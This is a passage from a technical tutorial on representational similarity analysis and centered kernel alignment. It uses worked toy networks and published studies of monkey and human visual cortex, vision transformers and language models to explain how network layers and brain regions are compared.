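The usual significance test for a correlation assumes that the data points are independent, but the distances in an RDM are not, because each pattern contributes to several of them. If network C had a different pattern for input a, three of the six distances would change. With 92 inputs, each pattern affects 91 distances.

RSA therefore uses a relabelling test. The analyst shuffles the input labels of one RDM, which reorders its rows and columns together, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating this many times shows what correlations arise when the labels no longer match. The p-value is the share of relabellings whose correlation is at least as high as the original one.

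Four letters allow only 24 relabellings, including the true one, so the p-value can't be below 1/24, or 0.042. For networks A and C, the true labels give a rank correlation of 0.886. Another relabelling gives the same value, and exchanging a with t and e with d gives 1. Three of the 24 relabellings, counting the true one, therefore give a correlation of at least 0.886, so the p-value is 0.125. If we wrongly treated the six distances as independent and shuffled them individually, 12 of the 720 possible orders would give a correlation at least as high, and the resulting p-value of 0.017 would make the correlation look significant.

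A significant result shows that two arrangements are related for these inputs, but not how much the correlation would change with other inputs. To estimate this, the analyst can use the bootstrap, which draws a new set of inputs at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation. The spread of the correlations over many draws estimates the uncertainty. When an input is drawn twice, the distance between its copies is trivially 0, so the analyst has to leave such pairs out.

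Most studies have tested only whether a result would hold for new people who saw the same pictures. A claim about vision in general also has to hold for new pictures. Testing for both by drawing people and pictures at random in each bootstrap sample greatly overestimates the uncertainty, because it counts the measurement noise about three times. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* provides a correction, and the corrected bootstrap is now the standard way to generalise to both new people and new pictures.

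If a model's RDM has a correlation of 0.3 with the RDMs of several people, the model may be poor or the measurements may be noisy. The noise ceiling helps to distinguish these cases by estimating the best score that any model could reach. People's RDMs differ, so no single RDM can match them all. Their average, suitably scaled, comes closest, and its mean correlation with the individual RDMs is the upper estimate. This estimate is slightly too high because the average includes each person's own data. Comparing each person's RDM with the average of the others gives the lower estimate.

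A score of 0.3 is excellent if the ceiling lies between 0.28 and 0.34, but poor if the ceiling is around 0.8. But reaching the ceiling does not prove that a model is right, because bad data lower the ceiling and several quite different models may then reach it.

### How noise inflates distances

Researchers can read an artificial network's activation values exactly, but brain measurements contain noise, which makes patterns look farther apart than they are. Noise moves each measured pattern in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions, almost every direction takes it farther from the other patterns.

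Suppose we could measure network C only with an instrument that adds an independent random error to each unit's value. If the errors have variance σ² and there are k units, the average squared distance we measure between two patterns is the true squared distance plus 2kσ². With three units and σ = 0.1, this adds 2 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.06. On average, the squared distance between t and d would double from 0.06 to 0.12, while that between a and t would rise only from 1.23 to 1.29.

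Adding the same amount to every squared distance is fairly harmless, because it changes neither their order nor their correlation with another table. But measurement error often increases some distances more than others. If two pictures appear close together in time, their measurements may share part of the error, which cancels out when one pattern is subtracted from the other. The distance between those two patterns then increases less than the rest, so the order of the distances can change even though the brain's patterns have not.

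Cross-validated distances remove this bias. The researcher measures every pattern at least twice, in separate runs with independent errors. To compare two patterns, the researcher subtracts one from the other within each run, then multiplies the differences from two runs unit by unit and adds up the products. An ordinary squared distance multiplies each difference by itself, so the squared errors add to the distance. The cross-validated distance multiplies errors from one run by independent errors from another, and these products average 0.

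For example, suppose two inputs have identical patterns, and noise alone produces a difference of (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) in the first run and (0.2, 0.1, −0.1) in the second. The ordinary squared distance is 0.06 in each run. The cross-validated estimate is 0.02 − 0.02 − 0.01, or −0.01. A real distance can't be negative, but when the true distance is 0, some estimates have to fall below 0 for the average to be 0. Analysts should therefore keep negative values, because replacing them with 0s would bring the bias back.

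Neighbouring voxels also tend to share noise, so a further refinement rescales the patterns to give less weight to differences along directions where the noise is large. The resulting Mahalanobis distance reflects how reliably one could use the measurements to tell two inputs apart. Its cross-validated version, the crossnobis distance, is now widely recommended for fMRI.

*A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, a 2025 preprint with public reviews, describes free software that combines these methods. The software estimates distances, compares RDMs, and runs the corrected bootstrap and tests against the noise ceiling. If a model has adjustable parts, such as weights for different groups of features, it can fit them on some people or pictures and test them on others. *MNE-RSA* (van Vliet, Appelhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes another Python package, for fMRI and for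 recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity.

For an artificial network, the analyst can usually skip the corrections for measurement noise. The results may still not hold for other inputs, because 24 or 92 pictures are a small sample of what a network could process. Networks trained from different random initial weights also vary, much as people do, so a result from one network may not hold for another.

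### Monkeys and people looking at the same pictures

The first major RSA study compared the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys and humans. This region, towards the end of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, seemed to be organised differently in the two species. Researchers had described monkey IT as a continuous map of shapes and human IT as divided by category, but the human experiments had mostly assumed the categories in advance.

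Kriegeskorte and his co-authors used 92 colour photographs of single objects on a grey background, including faces, bodies, fruit and tools. The monkey data came from an earlier experiment by Roozbeh Kiani and others, in which two monkeys saw more than 1,000 pictures, including these 92, for about a tenth of a second each. Electrodes had recorded 674 neurons, one at a time. Four people saw the same 92 pictures in an fMRI scanner while watching for colour changes in a small cross. For each person, the researchers used separate data to select the 316 voxels in IT that responded most strongly to pictures.

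Each species' RDM contained 92 × 91/2 = 4,186 values of 1 − r. The two RDMs had a correlation of 0.49, and none of 10,000 random relabellings produced one as high. The match is impressive because electrodes and scanners measure very different things, and the researchers had not selected neurons or voxels to increase it. But a correlation of 0.49 means that one RDM accounts for only about 24% of the variance in the other. Because the monkeys were measured with electrodes and the humans with scanners, the study can't show how much of the remaining difference is due to species.

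Kriegeskorte and colleagues also used hierarchical clustering, with average linkage. Both trees first separated animate from inanimate objects, and the animate branch had separate groups for faces and bodies. The face group included both human and animal faces, although these look quite different. Fruit and vegetables were on the inanimate side.

RSA alone could not have shown this, because you can't tell from a correlation of 0.49 what the two brains have in common. Multidimensional scaling had suggested the same categories, but points can occupy different parts of a plot without forming separate groups. Clustering tested whether the categories would emerge without labels. The important evidence is that it produced the same main branches in two independent data sets, but not in the early visual cortex, which processes simpler features.

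To measure this difference, the researchers converted the dissimilarities to percentiles and subtracted the average for pairs within a category from the average for pairs that crossed the animate–inanimate boundary. The gap was 36 percentile points in human IT and between 2 and 7 in the early visual cortex, depending on how many voxels they included. Yet the RDMs of these two regions had a correlation of 0.38, not far below the correlation between the species, so correlations of similar size can reflect different kinds of agreement. Pictures that produced similar patterns in the early visual cortex also tended to do so in IT, both within categories and across them.

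The shared categories did not explain the whole match between monkeys and humans. Leaving out all pairs that crossed the animate–inanimate boundary gave these correlations within smaller sets of pictures:

| Pictures compared | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| All animate objects | 0.51 |
| All inanimate objects | 0.20 |
| Human and animal faces | 0.31 |
| Human faces only | −0.05 (not significant) |
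| Animal faces only | 0.12 (not significant) |

The researchers concluded that both species represent individual objects within a category in a consistent way. The correlation of 0.51 for animate objects is weak evidence for this, because those objects include faces and bodies, which form categories of their own. The result for faces may similarly depend on the difference between human and animal faces. The inanimate objects provide better evidence. Their correlation was lower, but it was about the same for natural (0.19) and artificial objects (0.23), so the division between natural and artificial does not explain it.

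The lack of agreement about human faces may mean that each species distinguishes its own members best. Human faces were farther apart in human IT than in monkey IT. Monkey and ape faces were farther apart in monkey IT, but that difference was not significant, and each set of faces had only 12 pictures. The researchers suggested the idea for later work to test.

They also compared single pictures across species, by correlating each picture's 91 distances in one species with its 91 distances in the other. The correlation was significant for about two-thirds of the pictures. The two that matched worst were an aubergine and the back of a human head, the only two pictures that the human subjects had described as ambiguous. This fits the idea that IT responds to what a person takes an object to be as well as to how it looks.

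None of the computational models reproduced the categories. Most were simple, such as the pixels, blurred and black-and-white versions of the images, silhouettes, colour histograms and a model of the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. The most advanced, from a family of models called HMAX, used features taken from fragments of natural images. Kriegeskorte's review later compared human IT with a range of models using rank correlation, and none of those designed to mimic visual processing accounted well for the distances in IT.

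Because these models failed, simple visual similarity probably doesn't explain the clusters, though an untested visual feature might. Kriegeskorte and his co-authors suggested that evolution and experience had made IT's features good for telling categories apart, and that a successful model would need to learn such features from labelled examples. They also considered that IT's features might serve to infer properties one can't see, such as what an object is for, with the categories as a by-product. The RDMs fit either account, and they depend on the choice of pictures, 24 of which were faces.

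Later studies have used the method to combine types of measurement with different strengths. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* compares RDMs for 24 objects from three sources: fMRI, which shows where activity occurs; electroencephalography (EEG), which shows when it occurs; and the layers of an artificial network. It uses Spearman's correlation, following the same basic procedure as the toy example.

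### Centered kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers more often compare layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Linear CKA is closely related to RSA but uses inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two patterns is the sum of their unit-by-unit products, so it is large and positive when the patterns point in a similar direction.

The analyst first centres each unit's activity by subtracting its average over all inputs. For network A, the averages are 0.55 and 0.525, so a becomes (0.35, −0.425) and e becomes (0.25, −0.225). Their inner product is 0.0875 + 0.0956, or about 0.183. If K is the table of inner products for one layer and L is the table for the other, with the same inputs in the same order, then

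CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all entries, including the diagonal. The result lies between 0 and 1. For networks A and C it is 0.98.

The table of inner products contains the same information as the table of distances, because the squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. For a and e in network A, this is 0.303 + 0.113 − 0.366 = 0.05, the square of 0.224. CKA and RSA differ only in how they weight this information.

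RSA is even more closely connected to linear CKA when it accounts for the dependence among distances that share an input. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) introduced a "whitened" comparison that does this. If the noise is independent and equally large for all inputs, one version of the whitened comparison gives exactly the same score as linear CKA. The Python toolbox calculates that score with the CKA formula because it is faster.

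Linear CKA does not change when a layer's state space is rotated or reflected, or when its units are reordered, because inner products stay the same. Multiplying every activity value by the same number scales all the inner products equally, and the division in the formula cancels this out. Adding a constant to a unit's activity has no effect because centring removes it. RSA is also unaffected by these changes when it uses Euclidean distances and compares RDMs by correlation. With correlation distance, a rotation can alter the result because it can change the average across units.

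Rescaling a single unit generally changes the CKA and can change a cluster tree, even when the network's outputs stay the same. CKA also gives the most weight to the directions in which the patterns vary most, whether or not later layers use them.

A comparison needs enough inputs even when its score is high. If we exchange a with t and e with d in network C, so that each vowel takes the place of a consonant, its CKA with network A rises slightly, from 0.982 to 0.984.

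## Mapping a network's stages by comparing its layers

An analyst can also compare RDMs from the same network. Computing one for every layer and comparing them shows at which layers the arrangement of the inputs changes. These changes make up most of an overview of the network's processing.

### Four steps on a small network

Suppose network D reads the letters a, c, i and l. In print, a and c are round while i and l are thin, and a and i are vowels while c and l are consonants. The network has three hidden layers of two units each, with these activation patterns:

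| Letter | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** (round vowel) | (0.9, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.9) |
| **c** (round consonant) | (0.9, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.1) |
| **i** (thin vowel) | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.9) |
| **l** (thin consonant) | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.1) |

The analyst begins by computing an RDM for each layer. The six distances in each RDM take only three values here:

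| Pairs | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–c and i–l (same shape) | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| a–i and c–l (both vowels or both consonants) | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| a–l and c–i (nothing in common) | 0.825 | 0.640 | 0.825 |

We can read the stages from this table because it covers only four letters, but a table for a hundred inputs and forty layers would be too large to read this way. The next step is therefore to correlate the RDMs of every pair of layers. The correlation is 0.83 between layers 1 and 2, 0.13 between layers 2 and 3, and −0.44 between layers 1 and 3, so the largest change happens after layer 2. These scores don't show what changed, because they would be the same if the network had first grouped the letters into vowels and consonants and later grouped them by shape.

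To find out what changed, the analyst builds RDMs from candidate properties. Here, one RDM of 0s and 1s groups the letters by shape, and another groups them into vowels and consonants.

| Candidate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shape RDM** | 1.00 | 0.81 | −0.47 |
| **Vowel RDM** | −0.47 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

We can now add to the overview that the network groups letters first by shape and later by whether they are vowels. The two candidate RDMs have a correlation of −0.5 with each other for these letters, so a layer that closely matches one has to score below 0 on the other. The negative scores therefore don't mean that layer 1 pushes vowels apart.

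For pictures, the candidate RDMs might be based on pixel differences, object category, and people's ratings of how related two objects are in meaning. The same comparison can follow a network through its training, as *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) does for the vectors that language models assign to words. The overview can include only properties that someone has turned into an RDM, and the inputs have to be varied enough that the candidate RDMs differ. With network A's letters, a, e, t and d, an RDM for vowels would be identical to an RDM for letters without a tall stroke.

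Finally, multidimensional scaling can place the layers on a map, with one point per layer instead of one per input. If the distance were 1 − r, where r is the correlation, layer 1 would be 0.17 from layer 2 and 1.44 from layer 3, and layers 2 and 3 would be 0.87 apart. No map can show these distances, because the route from layer 1 to layer 3 through layer 2 would be shorter than the direct one. Using the square root of 2(1 − r) fixes this. Layers 1 and 2 are then 0.58 apart, layers 2 and 3 are 1.32 apart, and layers 1 and 3 are 1.70 apart, so the map shows a short step followed by a long one. The map adds no information to the correlations, but it makes the route through a network with many layers much easier to see, and the analyst can add candidate properties, brain regions or other networks to it.

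### Vision networks and the visual cortex

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) made the best-known early case for this kind of analysis. It compared 37 model representations with recordings from the first major RSA study, in which humans saw 96 pictures and monkeys saw 92 of them. Most of the models were older designs from neuroscience and computer vision. The exception was an eight-layer deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled examples to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

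They measured dissimilarity by correlation distance and compared RDMs with a version of Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of entries that both RDMs rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It tends to be lower than Spearman's correlation for the same data.

| Brain region | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
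| **Human early visual cortex** | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| **Human IT** | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| **Monkey IT** | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The match with early visual cortex is best at layers 2 and 3 and then declines, while the match with inferior temporal (IT) cortex keeps rising until layer 7. The network's order of processing therefore resembles the brain's. Both matches are poor at layer 8, which holds one score for each of the 1,000 training categories.

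The noise ceiling for human IT ran from 0.26 to 0.48, so layer 7 came close but did not reach it. The best of the other models, a combination of all 27 older ones, scored 0.17. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also estimated how much of each RDM's variance a set of category RDMs could explain. After they added noise to the models to match the scanner's, the share was less than 16% for every older model, compared with 40% for human IT. The deep network's layers also fell short of IT on this measure. Layer 7 separated human from animal faces more strongly than IT did, but separated animate from inanimate objects less strongly.

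They then tested whether the deep network contained the missing distinctions in a weaker form. Using 884 other pictures, they trained three linear classifiers on layer 7 to detect animate things, faces and bodies. They weighted the classifiers' outputs and the network's eight layers to fit the human IT data, and always tested the fit on pictures they had left out. The weighted combination scored 0.38, well within the noise ceiling, while the same procedure reached only 0.13 with the older models. The deep network evidently had the information that IT emphasises, and the older models mostly lacked it. But the combination that scored 0.38 was fitted to brain data, and no layer of the network computes it.

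The title's contrast between supervised and unsupervised models is less well supported. The deep network was trained with labels, but it was also deeper than the other models and had more training. The older models that needed training had learned from just 884 pictures. Any of these differences could explain the deep network's advantage. Strong vision networks such as DINOv2 now learn without category labels, so researchers no longer have to compare a large supervised network with small unsupervised ones.

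Supervised training doesn't guarantee a good match with IT either. Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, computed RDMs for six layers of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, using the pictures from the first major RSA study. None of the RDMs correlated significantly with human IT. This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 result, where even a score of 0.03 was significant, and suggests that the match depends on the network or on details of the analysis.

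### Blocks of similar layers

Most recent vision networks are transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Every layer adds its output to the tokens it received and passes on the sum, an arrangement called a residual connection. The fifth number in a token at one layer therefore corresponds naturally to the fifth number at the next. This makes the correspondence problem much milder within one transformer, so researchers can compare its layers value by value as well as through RDMs or CKA.

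In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared each token at one layer with the same token at every other layer in a range of vision transformers, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. When plotted as a grid, the scores formed a few bright squares along the diagonal. Each square marked a run of consecutive layers that resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) reports the same pattern in DINOv2, its successor DINOv3 and a network trained with labels.

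Jacobs and colleagues point out that layers with similar activations may not perform similar operations, so a square isn't necessarily a stage of processing. They tested whether the squares are stages by building a simpler network in which a single layer, applied repeatedly, replaces a run of layers. An algorithm chose the boundaries between runs to make layers within a run as similar as possible and layers in different runs as different as possible. The simpler network then had to reproduce the original's activations at every layer as well as its answers.

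For DINOv2, two such layers recovered 96% of the original's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs, and three recovered 98%. On a smaller set of pictures, boundaries taken from the similarity grid usually worked better than random ones. In DINOv2 itself, replacing a layer with another from the same run of layers preserved accuracy, while replacing it with one from a different run ruined it. These results are much better evidence for stages than the bright squares in the similarity grid alone.

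*CAST* (2025) divides transformer layers into phases of feature extraction, compression and specialisation, and treats the boundaries in a CKA grid as confirmation that the phases perform fundamentally different operations. A drop in CKA shows that the arrangement of the inputs changed, but it can't identify the operation responsible. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (2026), which studies networks that classify particle collisions, more carefully uses CKA only to locate changes. *Loop to Look Better* (2026) uses CKA grids to choose which layers of a vision network to repeat, then bases its claim on how well the different choices perform. Repeating consecutive layers inside a block gave steadier improvements than repeating consecutive layers that crossed a strong boundary.

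The choice of similarity measure also affects how separate the stages look. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) compared all layers of two vision transformers on 10,000 photographs, using both CKA and a position-by-position correlation of their values. In the smaller network, the tokens before the first layer and the final output had a CKA of 0.58 but a correlation of 0.05. The network had changed the individual values almost completely but partly preserved the relations among the photographs. The two measures still ranked the pairs of layers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

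*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) points out that high similarity scores between neighbouring layers are also less informative in a transformer than they would be in NETtalk. The residual connection carries the previous layer's values forward, so a layer that adds little will resemble its neighbour whatever it computes. An analyst can remove this effect by comparing what each layer adds.

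### Language models

In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) gave eight openly available language models 400 puzzles and compared each layer with a candidate property, the puzzle's abstract pattern. Each puzzle is a sequence of words that follows a pattern such as ABCDDCBA, and the model has to supply the missing last word. There were 50 puzzles for each of eight patterns, and the words varied from puzzle to puzzle. The candidate RDM grouped the puzzles by pattern.

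In every model, the match was negligible in the early layers, peaked around the middle and fell towards the output. The peak came at 48% of the model's depth on average, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The models seem to group the sequences by pattern about halfway through and then turn to choosing a word. Because the words varied, the grouping can't come from the words.

The match could still come from a simpler property than the whole pattern. ABCDEEDC uses five different words and ABCAABCA only three, so a layer that encoded only the number of different words would partly match the candidate RDM. Comparing the layer with an RDM based on that number would test this.

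Models with a higher peak also solved more of the puzzles, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation is based on eight models in two groups. Three models with about 70 billion parameters solved at least 75% of the puzzles, and the other five solved less than 40%. Model size could account for both the peak and the accuracy.

Pinier and colleagues also compared the best layers with EEG recordings from 25 people solving the same puzzles. The correlation averaged 0.21 for activity recorded while people looked at the items, and −0.09 for activity between puzzles. In the abstract, Pinier and colleagues call the positive correlations moderate, but none was significant, with p-values from 0.12 to 0.20. After averaging by pattern, each RDM had only 28 distances, so the test had little power to detect a match or rule one out.

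RSA can also describe parts of a layer. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies it to attention heads, the components of a transformer that bring in information from other positions in the text. The inputs are lists of pairs followed by a question, as in "Ann, tea, Bob, milk, Ann", where the model should answer "tea". A second version still ends with "Ann" but puts Bob's pair first, which moves Ann's pair from first place to second.

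A head that tracks the pair's position should respond similarly to all lists in which the pair comes first, whatever the names are. Its table of similarities would have two solid blocks. A head that tracks the name should respond similarly to the two versions of each list, producing a diagonal line that links the blocks. Across 40 prompts, the heads that the researchers had assigned to an earlier stage produced strong blocks, while those assigned to a later stage produced blocks and a diagonal. The model apparently first identifies the relevant pair and then retrieves the word. The researchers had already selected the heads with a causal test, and used RSA to describe what the heads represent. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) similarly compares the heads of Qwen2-VL, an image-and-text model, with one table for the objects' positions and another for their colour and shape.

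### Keeping the neighbours and discounting the distances

A correlation between two RDMs weights every pair of inputs equally, including pairs so far apart that no later layer could confuse them. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that standard RSA does not distinguish agreement among close neighbours from agreement in the overall layout.

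Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) argue in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* that differences among the smallest distances between representations, and among the largest, are often uninformative. In brain data, differences among the smallest may be mostly noise. Differences among the largest may be peculiar to one person or network, because two inputs can be far apart in many directions.

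Their method, topological RSA, replaces each distance d using a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u:

- If d is at most l, the new value is 0.
- If d lies between l and u, the new value is (d − l)/(u − l).
- If d is at least u, the new value is 1.

The analyst then compares the transformed tables as in ordinary RSA. Lin and Kriegeskorte convert the distances to ranks before transforming them. We can do the same for networks A and C, whose rank correlation was 0.886, and set the thresholds at ranks 2 and 4. In both networks, a–e and t–d become 0, e–d becomes 0.5 and the other three pairs become 1. The two tables are now identical, because the networks' rankings differed only in the order of two small distances and the order of two large ones.

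As the thresholds move together, the transformed table approaches a graph that records only which inputs are neighbours. This graph is closely related to clustering. If we link every pair of inputs that are no farther apart than a given distance, the connected inputs form the same groups as cutting a single-linkage tree at that distance. The graph also records which members of a group are linked to each other, which the tree leaves out.

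Another variant measures distance along the graph, from neighbour to neighbour. Suppose the patterns for 40 inputs lie along a figure of eight. Moving the strands slightly apart where they cross barely changes the straight-line distances, but it removes a short cut, so the path along the graph gets longer for many pairs of inputs.

To test topological RSA, Lin and Kriegeskorte trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier from different random weights. They showed all the copies the same 62 pictures and tried to identify each layer of one copy from the average tables of the other nine. Transformed tables did as well as full RDMs when there was little noise, but worse when there was more. In brain scans of 24 people who saw the same pictures, the two did equally well at identifying eight visual regions, provided the thresholds weren't both low. Much of the exact distance information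 was therefore unnecessary for telling layers or regions apart, but discarding it didn't improve accuracy. Discarding it did improve the map of the network, where several layers overlapped with full RDMs but the transformed tables spread them out in a smoother progression from early to late.

Brown and Farivar's method avoids choosing thresholds by using persistent homology, which links points at every possible height and records which features appear and the range of heights over which they last. Clusters merge as in a single-linkage tree, but a ring of linked inputs may also form a loop, which disappears when links across the middle fill it in. Features that last over a wide range of heights are less likely to be noise.

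They illustrate the need for it with 1,000 points on the surface of a ring-shaped tube, which they flatten into a flat ring. The tube has two kinds of loop, one around the ring and one around the tube itself, and the flat ring has only the first. Yet the RDMs of the two shapes have a rank correlation of 0.986. Flattening a thin tube changes the distances very little, so this isn't exactly an error of RSA. But losing the second loop matters if the position around the tube carries information that later layers need.

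Brown and Farivar then reanalysed the first major RSA study, in which human and monkey IT had matched fairly well. They found that the two differed significantly in both clusters and loops. The monkey graph had several recognisable groups, such as faces, hands and animals, while the human graph had two large groups arranged around a loop. The species may differ in this way, but the different instruments used to measure them could also be responsible. The test resampled only the pictures, not the people or monkeys, so it can't rule out differences between individuals either.

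### Recovering the dimensions behind the similarities

Neither an RDM nor its graph of neighbours names the properties that make two inputs similar. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, propose a way to recover them. The method starts from a table S of similarities between n inputs, none of them negative, and looks for a table W with n rows and a small number of columns such that

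S ≈ WWᵀ, with every entry of W at least 0.

Each column is a dimension, and each entry is an input's loading on it. The predicted similarity of two inputs is the sum of the products of their loadings on each dimension. Since no loading is negative, a dimension can add to the predicted similarity but can't cancel what another dimension adds. This usually makes the dimensions easier to name than principal components, which have a positive and a negative end.

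For a network layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the activation patterns to similarities. If activations can be negative, the method uses a function that is 1 for identical patterns and falls towards 0 as their distance grows.
2. Hide some of the similarities, fit W to the rest with different numbers of dimensions, and keep the number that best predicts the hidden values.
3. Fit W again from 30 random starting points, and keep the solution that agrees best with the others.
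4. Look at the inputs with the highest loadings on each dimension and name what they share.

The second step is difficult because the entries of a similarity table constrain one another. If enough entries are visible, they practically determine the hidden ones, and the test no longer penalises unnecessary dimensions. Mahner and colleagues therefore train on only a sparse selection of entries. They warn that an unnecessary dimension may seem meaningful even though it describes only noise, so a sensible name doesn't prove that a dimension is real.

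In simulations, the method recovered the true dimensions well when each input loaded on only a few dimensions, and less well when the dimensions overlapped heavily. It also detected individual properties at higher noise levels than RSA could. RSA correlates a candidate property with the whole table, where other properties dilute its effect, while the factorisation separates the properties first. The simulations favoured the factorisation to some extent, because they generated similarities with the same formula it fits and gave it the correct number of dimensions.

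Mahner and colleagues also applied the method to human judgements, word associations, brain recordings and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The number of dimensions ranged from 2 to 268, and solutions from different starting points agreed well. For 1,854 pictures of objects, CLIP's dimensions included colours and whether an object is animate. The animate dimension is relevant to the 2014 study because it appeared even though CLIP learned from text that accompanied images instead of a fixed list of category labels. In a separate test on 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three objects, 35 dimensions predicted new choices with 64.0% accuracy. An established model that learned directly from the choices reached 64.1% with 66 dimensions.

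### One layer described in five ways

Layer 2 of network D is useful for comparing these methods, because it separates the letters by shape and by vowel almost equally.

| Method | Result for layer 2 |
|---|---|
| Tree (complete linkage) | {a, c} and {i, l} form at 0.40 and join at 0.64 |
| Map | A rectangle, 0.5 wide and 0.4 high, with a letter at each corner |
| Persistent homology | A loop a–c–l–i that forms at 0.50 and fills in at 0.64 |
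| Factorisation | Four dimensions: round, thin, vowel and consonant |
| Correlation with candidates | 0.81 with the shape RDM and 0.10 with the vowel RDM |

The tree shows only the shapes, because the gap between them is slightly larger than the gap between vowels and consonants. The vowel-consonant division is lost among the lowest joins, as nationality probably would be in a tree for Hinton's family network.

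The map shows both distinctions without distortion because this layer has only two units. A flat map of a layer with hundreds of units would distort some distances, as Bullinaria found. The loop is also real, but a reader could mistake it for a sign of a cyclical property, such as the direction of a line. Any two independent yes-or-no properties place four inputs at the corners of a rectangle, which forms a loop if the diagonals are longer than the sides.

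For the factorisation, one table of similarities that fits the distances has 0.205 for a letter with itself, 0.125 for two letters of the same shape, 0.080 for two vowels or two consonants, and 0 for letters with nothing in common. Four dimensions reproduce it exactly if each letter has a loading of 0.35 on its shape and 0.28 on being a vowel or a consonant. Unlike the branches of a tree, the groups these dimensions describe can overlap without one containing the other. We have to supply the number of dimensions ourselves, because six pairs of letters are far too few to choose it by hiding entries in the table.

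The correlation of 0.10 with the vowel RDM is the most misleading result. It suggests that the layer hardly distinguishes vowels from consonants, although a and c are 0.4 apart. We can correct this by fitting both candidate RDMs together, as Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte did when they combined category RDMs. The squared distances in layer 2 equal exactly 0.25 times the shape RDM plus 0.16 times the vowel RDM.

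## Whether similar distance patterns imply similar processing

The correlations between network D's layers and the shape RDM were easy to interpret because we built the shape RDM from a known property. When both RDMs come from complex systems, such as a brain region and a network layer, nobody knows in advance which properties produced either of them. Researchers have still drawn two conclusions from a high correlation. One is that the systems represent the same properties of their inputs, and the other is that they go through similar steps from input to output.

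If two networks represent the same properties, it doesn't follow that they carry out the same calculation, or vice versa. Two networks may both represent whether a list of numbers contains a repeat, although one sorts the list and the other counts how often each number appears. Two networks with identical weights carry out the same calculation even if they represent different properties, like the earlier networks for temperatures and musical notes.

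*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) argues that a high correlation is not enough by itself to infer a similar mechanism. It quotes a 2015 review by Kriegeskorte, which stated that deep networks learn representations "highly similar to representations in human and nonhuman primate IT cortex". The paper accepts that many researchers use such wording as shorthand for a similar geometry, but says the wording encourages readers to infer a similar mechanism.

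### Features that occur together

Suppose one network detects vowels and another detects tall strokes, and their RDMs contain only 0s and 1s. For the letters a, e, t and d, the two RDMs are identical. If we replace t with c, a consonant without a tall stroke, the first network groups c with d, while the second groups it with a and e. The correlation between the RDMs drops to 0, although neither network has changed.

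Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading match a mimic effect and the dependence on the choice of inputs a modulation effect. In their simplest demonstration, each input is a point with two coordinates, and two systems transform it by known functions. In the first system, the similarity of two inputs is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the Euclidean distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the second, similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs, measured from the origin.

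Researchers compared two systems, one sensitive to the distance between points and the other to the angle between them. They first drew 100 points from two clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 apart and have a cosine of only 0.25, so both systems separate the clusters, and their similarity tables were highly correlated. For clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), the centres are still 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, with a cosine of 1. Only the distance-based system separates these clusters, so the correlation was low.

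An ordinary confound is a feature that occurs together with a category, such as grass in pictures of cows. The mimic effect requires a second-order confound, where the distances between categories on one feature also resemble the distances on another. For example, glossy balloons and light bulbs are similar in shape and in how they reflect light, while dogs differ from light bulbs in both. For such objects, a system that responded only to reflectance and one that responded only to shape could have very similar RDMs.

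### Networks that read a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether this can happen in deep networks by training VGG-16, an image classifier, on small photographs in ten categories. They measured the distances between the categories at its last convolutional layer, which feeds the part of the network that chooses a category. They then changed one pixel in each photograph so that its location revealed the category. To choose the locations, a search program tried random sets and adjusted the best ones until the distances between locations had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the network's distances between categories. If cats and dogs were close together in the network, for example, their pixels tended to be close together in the picture.

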